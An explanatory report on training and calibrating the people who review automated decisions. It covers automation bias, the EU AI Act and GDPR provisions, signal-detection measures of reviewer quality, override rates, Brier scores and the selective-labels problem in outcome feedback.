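# Training and calibrating the people who review automated decisions

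## What reviewers of automated decisions do, and what training the law asks for

Many organisations use software to make or recommend decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan, or which defendant waits for trial at home. Often a person, the reviewer, sees the output before it takes effect and may accept, change or reject it. Legislators in Europe and elsewhere treat reviewers as a safeguard against faulty systems, and some now require employers to train them. Reviewers who have attended a course may still miss a system's mistakes, so judging the value of this training requires evidence about how they perform afterwards.

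An officer in a benefits agency might review a file in which the system has found a gap between the income a claimant declared and the tax authority's records, and has recommended recovering an overpayment. The officer can confirm the debt, reduce it or cancel it. The gap may reflect undeclared earnings, a misplaced comma or a job that ended halfway through the year, and the officer can easily open the payslips that would settle the matter. Australia ran a scheme of this kind, Robodebt, from 2016 to 2019. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes how the notices were checked. Staff were formally responsible for checking them, but many let them through without proper review, under internal targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

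### The reviewer's task and its typical errors

An override is any decision by a reviewer that departs from the system's recommendation, whether or not the decision is correct. For example, an officer who cancels a debt overrides the system whether the debt is false or real.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without weighing the evidence against it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan distinguishes two resulting kinds of error in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when the officer confirms the debt even though the payslips in the file contradict it. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The same officer might miss that the agency has been underpaying a claimant if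 the software searches only for overpayments.

Complacency means checking the system less than its reliability warrants, whereas automation bias is a fault in weighing the evidence. A complacent reviewer may not open the payslips at all. This can go on for months without any visible mistake, as long as the system happens to be right.

Besides accepting wrong advice (over-reliance), reviewers also reject correct advice (under-reliance). The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for a general reluctance to trust an algorithm even when people know it is more accurate (*Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious will lead them to reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so whether claimants end up better off depends on the proportions.

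### Three meanings of calibration

Calibrating a reviewer means bringing their judgements into line with a standard. People who write about review use the word with three different standards in mind, and a programme can do well on one and badly on another.

In some calibration exercises, officers decide the same files and then compare their decisions with each other's or with an answer key prepared by a senior colleague. This makes decisions more consistent, so a claimant's debt depends less on which officer handles the file. It doesn't correct mistakes that all the officers share or errors in the key.

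Calibration can also mean matching reliance to the system's real error rate. Suppose the system is wrong in 10 of every 100 recommendations, and each file has only two possible answers. An officer who accepts everything leaves 10 files wrong. An officer who knows the error rate but overrides 10 files at random will, on average, correct one error and turn nine correct recommendations into wrong answers. Nine of the original errors remain, so 18 files end up wrong. Knowing the error rate therefore helps a reviewer little unless they can also tell which cases are doubtful. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Whether that is too often depends on how often the system was right and which recommendations the officers did not follow.

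The most demanding standard is whether a reviewer's judgements match what later happened, such as whether a debt survived an appeal or a released defendant came back to court. This is the kind of calibration that matters most to the people affected, but the outcomes are known late, and in some cases never.

### What training programmes contain

Programmes draw on a small stock of components, which organisations combine in different ways:

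- Instruction about bias tells reviewers, in a lecture, a leaflet or an online module, that people tend to over-rely on automated outputs.
- Practice on cases with known failures, or error exposure, has reviewers work through examples in which the system actually went wrong.
- Seeded cases are test cases with known answers that the organisation places among real ones, without the reviewer knowing which they are.
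- Outcome feedback tells reviewers what later happened in the cases they decided.
- Periodic retesting repeats an assessment after weeks or months, to see whether what reviewers learnt has lasted.

Instruction is the cheapest component, but it may produce no record beyond attendance. The other components all produce some record of how a reviewer decided, or of how the decision turned out, which an employer or a regulator could inspect.

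### The AI Act

Three provisions of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, are relevant to the training of reviewers. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, as the benefits agency does.

Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff in general. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, softened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", taking into account people's existing knowledge and the context of use, but need not guarantee a specific level in any individual. The legislators explained that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The European Commission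 is to publish practical examples of compliance.

The older wording was not very strict in practice either. *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), a Dutch guide from before the amendment, reports the Commission's advice that organisations did not have to measure each person's literacy or obtain certificates. It adds that a demonstrable lack of literacy could still be considered when an incident was assessed, for instance if poor training had caused it. On that reading, training is partly a defence for when something goes wrong.

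Two further articles deal with review itself, but they apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build and supply a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which is the Act's description of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since an officer who can define automation bias may still confirm a false debt.

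The duty to ensure that reviewers are trained falls on the deployer. Under *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not specify training hours, a syllabus, an examination or how often training must be refreshed, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. Article 14 forbids deployers of these systems to act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under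 EU or national law.

Neither of these articles applies yet. The amending regulation changed their dates but not their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, access to public benefits and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. They generally won't apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In December 2026, a European benefits agency with an older system must therefore support the AI literacy of its staff under the Act, but it may have more than three years before it must assign trained reviewers.

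Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they control them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Anyone checking the effect of training by comparing reviewers' decisions with later outcomes needs records of this kind. Six months may well be too short for that comparison. Green describes two American risk tools, one for child welfare and one for criminal defendants, that predict events over the following two years.

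*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods of compliance testing are hard to apply to a requirement such as effective oversight. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but has to observe a reviewer at work to confirm that the reviewer remains aware of over-reliance, let alone resists it.

### Data protection law and the guidance on meaningful intervention

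An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the benefits officer. Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not mention training, but training is relevant because an organisation that wants to stay outside the article has to show that its reviewers take a real part in decisions. European data protection authorities hold that human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and that an organisation cannot escape the rule by fabricating that involvement.

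In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice of the EU further limited when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The Court held that a case counts as automated decision-making under that article if the decision on a person's application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, even if a human takes the final decision. A Dutch government letter on file with the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) sets out this reading. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's summary, an Austrian court ruled that the organisation must therefore train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

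The Dutch authority's guidance is far more detailed than the legislation. The consultation version of March 2025 suggests that reviewers should learn which factors they must consider, how the algorithm reaches its outcome, how often it makes mistakes and when its output is likely to be wrong. They should be able to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting one. The course should cover both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, and should not present the algorithm as infallible or as better than people. It should also assure reviewers that they can reject an outcome without suffering for it. In Poland, by contrast, a trainer warned employment advisers against correcting the profiles that an algorithm had assigned to job seekers.

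To check reviewers' knowledge, a trainer might ask how the output would change if certain variables changed, or which inputs weigh most. To check their conduct, the authority proposes what it calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or false outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. It also suggests refresher courses, feedback to reviewers on their accuracy, and occasional cases that they decide without the algorithm. These are the seeded cases, feedback and retesting in the list above, but the authority sets no frequency or pass mark for them and describes its document as a tool to adapt, not a checklist. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly.

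The final version appeared on 23 July 2025. It offers examples and questions to help organisations, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a notice on a Dutch government website. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), a short summary by a service that tracks regulation, mentions comprehensive training programmes and continuing monitoring with metrics such as override rates.

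The EDPS covers similar ground in its 2025 report, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It says training should cover at least how the system works, its limits, the actions reviewers can take, the tools for taking them, and the aim of the review. Explaining the aim may include telling reviewers which type of error is worse, since a bank may worry more about blocking honest customers and a breast clinic more about missing a cancer. Where a task has no objectively correct answer, reviewers need criteria for what counts as a good decision. The EDPS also wants reviewers to see a sample of the system's actual failures and learn how to respond to the common ones. It notes that research has shown that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. This is the most specific claim about training in any of the European texts, and experiments can test it.

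The EDPS recommends following the course with awareness checkpoints, which are short tasks or simulated anomalies during the working day that make reviewers re-engage with the system. It models these on airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

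All these rules and recommendations assume that a suitably prepared person can catch the system's errors. Green argues that policymakers adopted this assumption without examining it. The argument starts from a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen require human discretion, including Canada's directive on automated decisions, under which a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The remaining seven require meaningful human involvement. One of these is a Washington State law that allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in certain instances but requires high-impact decisions to be "subject to meaningful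 human review". Green counts this law among the texts that require a reviewer to have the competence, as well as the authority, to override the system.

Green finds two flaws in such policies. The first is empirical. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid because, read literally, they don't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement. Giving reviewers discretion does not solve the problem either, since studies show that people judge the quality of algorithmic outputs poorly and are typically wrong when they depart from an algorithm's advice. Green acknowledges contrary evidence, in particular an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The second flaw follows from the first. If review does not work, requiring it makes things worse, because it lends legitimacy to faulty systems and lets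 vendors and agencies shift the blame onto the lower-level employee who confirmed the decision.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof onto agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight is effective. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Without sufficient evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm in its decisions.

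The EDPS accepts much of the diagnosis, and a good part of its report discusses flawed assumptions about oversight, such as the assumption that operators know what to do and have the authority to do it. It still maintains that organisations can design oversight to work, and it takes four conditions for this from Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need the technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust of the reviewers themselves into the institution, for example through rotation, collective decisions and accountability in court.

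This reply is reasonable but limited. In Robodebt, people worked under conditions in which almost anyone would have failed, and such conditions can change. But the EDPS presents the four conditions as necessary. Their absence explains why review failed in a given agency, but meeting them does not guarantee that it will succeed in the next. An officer with time, authority, good information and good intentions may still miss what is wrong with a confident recommendation. The legal texts leave open whether training helps that officer.

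The two positions overlap on evidence. Laux's principles include publishing the results of empirical tests of how well human oversight performs, and Green would require such evidence before an agency uses an algorithm. They differ over what an agency may do before it has that evidence. Green would make it wait, while the EDPS would have it put safeguards in place, audit them regularly and correct the problems the audits reveal. This requires some agreed way of telling good review from bad.

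## How the quality of review is measured

Signal detection theory sorts an officer's decisions to confirm or cancel a debt into four outcomes. Overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a right recommendation is a false alarm, and accepting one is correct. An omission error, in which the officer overlooks a problem the system did not flag, is also a miss, but it is counted only if somebody checks the unflagged cases.

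Psychologists developed signal detection theory for observers who had to report a signal against background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to human oversight, with the system's errors as the signal. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report one on the evidence they perceive. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors, but point out that one must first choose a standard of fairness, which determines what counts as a hit or a miss.

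### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose each file leaves the officer with some level of doubt. False debts tend to raise more doubt than real ones, but the levels overlap because some real debts look odd and some false ones look ordinary. The officer overrides the system whenever the doubt passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' average levels of doubt, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the standard formulas, which assume that both groups have the same spread:

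d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H, the hit rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d′ is the converted hit rate minus the converted false-alarm rate, and c is the negative of their average. A reviewer with a d′ of zero overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. A high c means the reviewer needs strong evidence before objecting.

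A course that only tells officers to be more suspicious lowers their threshold but does not change d′, because they still see the same things in each file. To raise d′, a course has to change what they notice, for instance by teaching them how a job that ended halfway through the year produces a false income gap.

How well reviewers detect errors depends only partly on their training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are available to an overseer and whether the overseer detects them. If the payslips are not in the file, better-trained officers will still miss the error. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that the information people received beforehand and the design of information during the task both affected how well they detected errors in text that an AI system had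 extracted.

### Twenty errors in a thousand decisions

If an automated system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 12 and leaves 8. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 right decisions, that adds about 10 errors, so the total falls only from 20 to about 18. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 2%, the total rises to about 28, which is worse than no review. The break-even point is a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, which is this low because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

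The formulas show what happens when this reviewer's criterion or sensitivity changes (figures rounded):

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions overridden | Right decisions overridden | Override rate | Errors after review | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 (60%) | 10 (1%) | 2.2% | 18 | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| More suspicious | 14 (70%) | 20 (2%) | 3.4% | 26 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Less suspicious | 8 (41%) | 3 (0.3%) | 1.1% | 14 | 2.58 | 1.51 |
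| More sensitive | 14 (68%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1.9% | 12 | 3.00 | 1.04 |

By being more suspicious, the reviewer catches two more wrong decisions but also overturns about ten more right ones. If all errors count equally, the reviewer should object less often.

A plain count of errors, however, treats both kinds as equally bad. If confirming a false debt does five times as much harm as cancelling a real one, the original reviewer and the more suspicious one do the same total harm. At higher ratios, the more suspicious reviewer does less. The EDPS's suggestion that reviewers learn which type of error is worse is in effect advice about where to set the criterion. Greater sensitivity reduces harm whether or not the two errors are weighted equally.

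These figures can be calculated only if somebody knows which 20 decisions were wrong. Often nobody does, and some outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way, a problem known as selective labels. Even when all the errors are known, 20 are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval on the 60% catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. An agency that measured 60% before a course and 75% after it, on 20 errors each time, could not conclude that the course had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, it would need about 150 errors in each period, which means reviewing about 7,500 decisions before the course and 7,500 after it.

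The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Ten wrongful overrides in 980 are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, a range that includes the break-even point, so a thousand decisions are too few to tell whether this reviewer does more good than harm. A trainer can get more precise estimates from a test set with many more errors than usual, but because people miss more targets when targets are rare, the reviewer's catch rate on the test will probably be higher than in ordinary work.

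### Training effects on suspicion and on sensitivity

Researchers can easily mistake greater suspicion for better judgment, as work on fake news shows. Bad News is a browser game in which players spread misinformation to learn the techniques. Early evaluators found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, and took this as a sign that the game worked. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe a re-analysis that two of them had done using methods based on signal detection. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false.

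One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 Indian participants, who all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. The later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that with certain choices of test items, a shift in bias alone could look like a benefit of the game. Anyone testing a course for reviewers should therefore include both correct and incorrect recommendations, and rotate the cases between the tests given before and after the course.

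Some training raises sensitivity. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute session on typical flaws such as malformed text and inconsistent shadows, and then judged 40 more. The researchers randomised which set of images came first. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, and sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36. The criterion moved by 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, which was not statistically significant.

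Most of that gain came from real images, which the analysts mistook for fakes less often. Earlier courses had tended to make this mistake more common. Kamali and colleagues cite one that raised the detection of generated faces by almost 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points, so part of its success may have come from a greater readiness to call any face fake. The analysts weren't reviewing a system's recommendations, and they took the second test straight after the session. Still, half an hour of concrete examples was enough to raise d′, at least for a while.

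### Reliance measures and override rates

Most research on AI advice uses simpler measures than d′. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Agencies are more likely to have figures on overrides. Each measure has a blind spot, as the original reviewer from the example shows:

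| Measure | Definition | In the example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts | 8 of 20 (40%) | Right recommendations overturned: a reviewer who rejects everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Under-reliance | Share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects | 10 of 980 (1%) | Errors missed: a reviewer who accepts everything scores a perfect 0% |
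| Override rate | Share of all recommendations that the reviewer rejects | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | Whether the overrides were right |
| Override precision | Share of overrides that correct an error | 12 of 22 (55%) | Errors the reviewer never objected to: one correct override and 19 misses give 100% |

Over-reliance is the miss rate and under-reliance the false-alarm rate, so an evaluator who has both can work out d′ and c.

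An agency can calculate its override rate without knowing which decisions were right, which is probably why the rate appeals as a monitoring measure. But a rate near zero may mean that the system is nearly always right or that officers have stopped opening the payslips. A high rate may come from attentive officers correcting a bad system or from officers who distrust a good one. The reviewer in the example overrides 22 decisions and leaves about 18 errors, whereas overriding 22 decisions at random would leave about 41. The more sensitive reviewer in the earlier table overrides fewer decisions than the original reviewer and leaves fewer errors. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but a target for the rate would push officers to override more or less often regardless of what the files contained.

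Override precision is more informative if it is compared with the system's error rate. Random overrides are correct as often as the system is wrong. In the example, the system is wrong 2% of the time, so an override precision of 55% is far better than chance. If the system were wrong half the time, 55% would be close to guessing.

These measures are also harder to apply when a case has more than two possible answers. An officer who cuts a false debt of €3,000 to €1,000 has overridden a wrong recommendation, but the resulting decision is still wrong.

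An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the system or may have made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence. An agency whose officers see the recommendation as soon as they open the file can't calculate either measure, because it has no first answer to compare. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay participants, so it's uncertain how relevant they are to trained officers.

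Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated comparable rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people initially disagreed with the system, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right. These pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. (Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.) Their model implies that people should accept more advice when the system is more accurate than they are, but that doing so can hurt when they are more accurate. The best criterion therefore depends on the pairing of reviewer and system.

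### More reliance without better discrimination

An experiment on used-car prices shows how far accuracy can rise without any clear gain in sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. A language model had assessed each listing from its photographs and technical data, and was right on 75% of them, judged against answers from three car experts. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Other groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the data, a written explanation, or both.

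The researchers measured appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which a participant either accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Because each decision had only two possible answers, this is the same as accuracy. It was 61.8% in the group that saw only the verdict and 66.9% in the group that saw everything, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.011).

The second group accepted right advice more often than the first (77.4% of cases against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Since the advice was right three times out of four, the gain outweighed the loss. With these rates, the formulas above give a d′ of about 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, a difference well within chance variation for about 240 wrong recommendations per group. The criterion rises from about 0.31 to 0.56. Mishra and colleagues compared the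 rates directly and also concluded that the groups differed almost exactly as they would have if the second group had simply agreed with the system more often.

Showing people that the separate verdicts agreed raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them a disagreement had almost no effect. Agreement was in fact uninformative, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants could not discover this because they never learned how their decisions had turned out.

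Across all groups, participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, but they corrected mistakes in only 9.7% of the recommendations. Override precision was therefore about 32%, not far above the 25% expected from random overrides. Every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted every recommendation, which would have given 75% accuracy. An agency with reviewers like these could improve its accuracy figures by training them to override less often, but they would then catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

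## How reviewers are calibrated against later outcomes

The people who judged used-car prices for Mishra and colleagues never learned how their decisions turned out. Many reviewers are in the same position at work because, after they confirm or override a recommendation, another department deals with the consequences. Outcome feedback means telling reviewers what happened after their decisions. Lending is a simple example because a borrower either repays or defaults. Suppose a bank's system recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and an officer makes the final decision.

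### From decision to feedback

A complete feedback loop has six steps:

1. The officer reads the application and, before seeing the recommendation, records a judgement and a probability, such as a 10% chance of default.
2. The bank stores the system's recommendation, the software version and the contents of the file as they stood that day.
3. The officer sees the recommendation and makes the final decision, with a reason if it is an override.
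4. The bank waits for a period fixed in advance, say two years, and then establishes whether the borrower defaulted.
5. An analyst links the outcome to the stored record and compares it with the officer's probability, the system's recommendation and the final decision.
6. The officer receives the results, loan by loan and as a summary over many loans.

The officer records a judgement before seeing the system's output, as in the experiments on AI advice, so that the analyst can tell the officer's own mistakes from those made by deferring to the system. The waiting period is fixed so that the bank doesn't compare a loan that has run for three years with one that has run for three months. The logs that Article 26 of the AI Act will require contain only what the system generates automatically, so a bank that keeps nothing else will have no record of the officer's first judgement.

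Asking reviewers for a probability takes extra effort, but a decision alone contains little information. An officer who approves a loan after estimating a 2% risk of default leaves the same entry in the file as one who estimates 14%.

### The Brier score and the calibration curve

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For each loan, the analyst subtracts what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) from the officer's stated probability of default, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all N loans:

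Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and an officer who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for both possible outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.

A calibration curve shows which of an officer's stated probabilities are too high or too low. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) calls people well calibrated if, over the long run, 70% of the things they give a 70% probability turn out to be true. To draw the curve, the analyst groups the loans by stated probability of default and plots the share of each group that defaulted against that probability. A well-calibrated officer's points lie on the diagonal.

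Suppose three officers assess the same 20 loans. Ten are fairly safe, and one of these defaults. The other ten are riskier, and four default.

| Officer | Stated risk, safer ten (10% default) | Stated risk, riskier ten (40% default) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 0.165 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| C | 0% | 70% | 0.215 |

Officers A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B gives every borrower the overall average risk, which doesn't help a lender choose between them. The ability to separate borrowers who default from those who repay is called resolution. Officer C has the same resolution as A but scores worse than B because C's risk estimates are too extreme. C needs to make less extreme estimates, while B needs to learn what distinguishes one loan from another. Twenty loans would be far too few to tell the three officers apart in practice, since one default in ten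 loans is compatible with a true default rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

If the system also produces probabilities, the analyst can score them on the same loans and see whether the officer's are any better.

### Two officers with 50 overrides each

Suppose two officers each approve 50 loans in a year that the system refused. Six of the first officer's borrowers default (12%), and 12 of the second's do (24%). The 95% intervals for these rates, about 6% to 24% and 14% to 37%, overlap. Even if both officers approved equally risky loans, their default counts would differ by six or more about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 12% and 24%, the bank would need about 160 of these overrides from each officer. At 50 a year, that would take more than three years, plus the time needed to see whether the last loans default.

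The default rates also don't show whether the overrides were worthwhile. If a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €5,000, lending is profitable if fewer than one in six borrowers default. At those amounts, the first officer's overrides earned €14,000 and the second's lost €22,000. But the intervals for both default rates include one in six, so a manager who promotes the first officer and retrains the second may be responding to luck.

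The lender can at least see whether borrowers repaid after these approvals. Suppose the first officer also turned 50 of the system's approvals into refusals. Nobody will find out whether those applicants would have repaid. Of this officer's 100 overrides, 44 led to loans that borrowers repaid, and anywhere from none to all 50 of the refusals may have prevented a default. Override precision is therefore somewhere between 44% and 94%.

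A loan officer learns of every default among approved loans but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer who takes this feedback seriously will probably refuse more applicants, whether or not that improves the decisions.

### Selective labels

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes its description of the selective labels problem from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), who wrote that observed outcomes are "themselves a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". Their main example was bail, where a court can see whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge has released that defendant.

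*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some child welfare outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for children whose cases the agency has decided to investigate. Hotline screeners can learn that an investigation did not lead to a placement, but they cannot learn from this measure whether they were right to screen out other calls. This feedback could push them towards investigating less, just as similar feedback pushes a loan officer towards lending less.

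The cases with known outcomes are also unrepresentative. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports research showing that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. The same must be true when a bank scores its officers on approved loans alone.

### Late, distorted and lucky outcomes

Even when an outcome exists, it may arrive too late for the officer to learn from it. Two years after a decision, the officer may have forgotten the file or changed jobs. The bank may also have replaced the system, so lessons about when to distrust the old software may not apply to the new one.

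The recorded outcome is often a proxy for the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* treats rearrest and failure to appear as proxies, and rearrest depends on police activity as well as on what the defendant did. A benefits agency can check whether a debt survives an appeal, but many people don't appeal. If a claimant pays a false debt without appealing, the officer's mistake looks like a correct decision.

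Decisions can also change the outcomes later used to judge them. If a family gets help after a child welfare worker opens a case, and no harm follows, the record looks the same as if there had never been any danger. *Ground(less) Truth* calls these intervention effects. They are hard to correct for because the record shows only what happened under the decision that was made, not what would have happened under the other.

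*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, since the result usually depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. By luck alone, an officer who consistently picks loans with a 12% risk of default will see between 2 and 10 defaults in about 95% of batches of 50. The paper adds that a sensible decision can score badly if the outcome reflects information the person didn't have. If a borrower hid a second loan from the bank and then defaulted, for example, the default isn't evidence that the officer judged poorly. The bank therefore stores each file as it stood on the day of the decision.

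### Comparing reviewers at equal approval rates

Several methods deal with missing outcomes, and each relies on an assumption. Lakkaraju et al. and Kleinberg et al. developed ways to compare decision-makers at the same approval rate, so that nobody looks good merely by being strict.

Suppose the bank assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of which 90 default (10%). The strict officer approves 800, of which 64 default (8%). The strict officer's lower default rate may come from better judgement or just from refusing more applicants. To find out, the analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 loans, removes the 100 that the system scored as riskiest, and counts the defaults among the remaining 800. If 40 of the removed loans defaulted, 50 defaults remain, compared with the strict officer's 64. At the same approval rate, the lenient officer's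 decisions combined with the system's score would then have led to 14 fewer defaults. That difference could still be due to chance, but not to different approval rates.

An analyst using this procedure, called contraction, can remove loans from the lenient officer's list but cannot add loans that the strict officer refused, because those have no outcomes. What the bank can learn is therefore limited by what its most lenient officer approves. If all officers refuse some kind of applicant, such as people who have just moved to the country, comparing officers cannot show whether those refusals are right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) is about this kind of agreement among experts, which it treats as a further limitation of existing methods.

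Equal-rate comparison also assumes that officers have the same goal. An officer who approves riskier loans because the bank wants to support new businesses will look careless if judged only by defaults.

### Random assignment and statistical adjustment

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because each officer receives about the same mix of applications. Many offices instead send the hardest files to their most experienced officers, who may then have the worst results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assigned decision-maker as an instrumental variable. The assignment must affect the decision, which requires officers who differ in how they decide, and it must be unrelated to anything unrecorded about the applicant, which random assignment guarantees. Officers must also influence repayment only through the decision, a condition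 that fails if an officer coaches borrowers after approving them.

With enough decision-makers, researchers can extrapolate from lenient to strict ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) do this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using the near-random assignment of bail judges. They assume that the extrapolation is accurate and that the judges' objectives are well specified.

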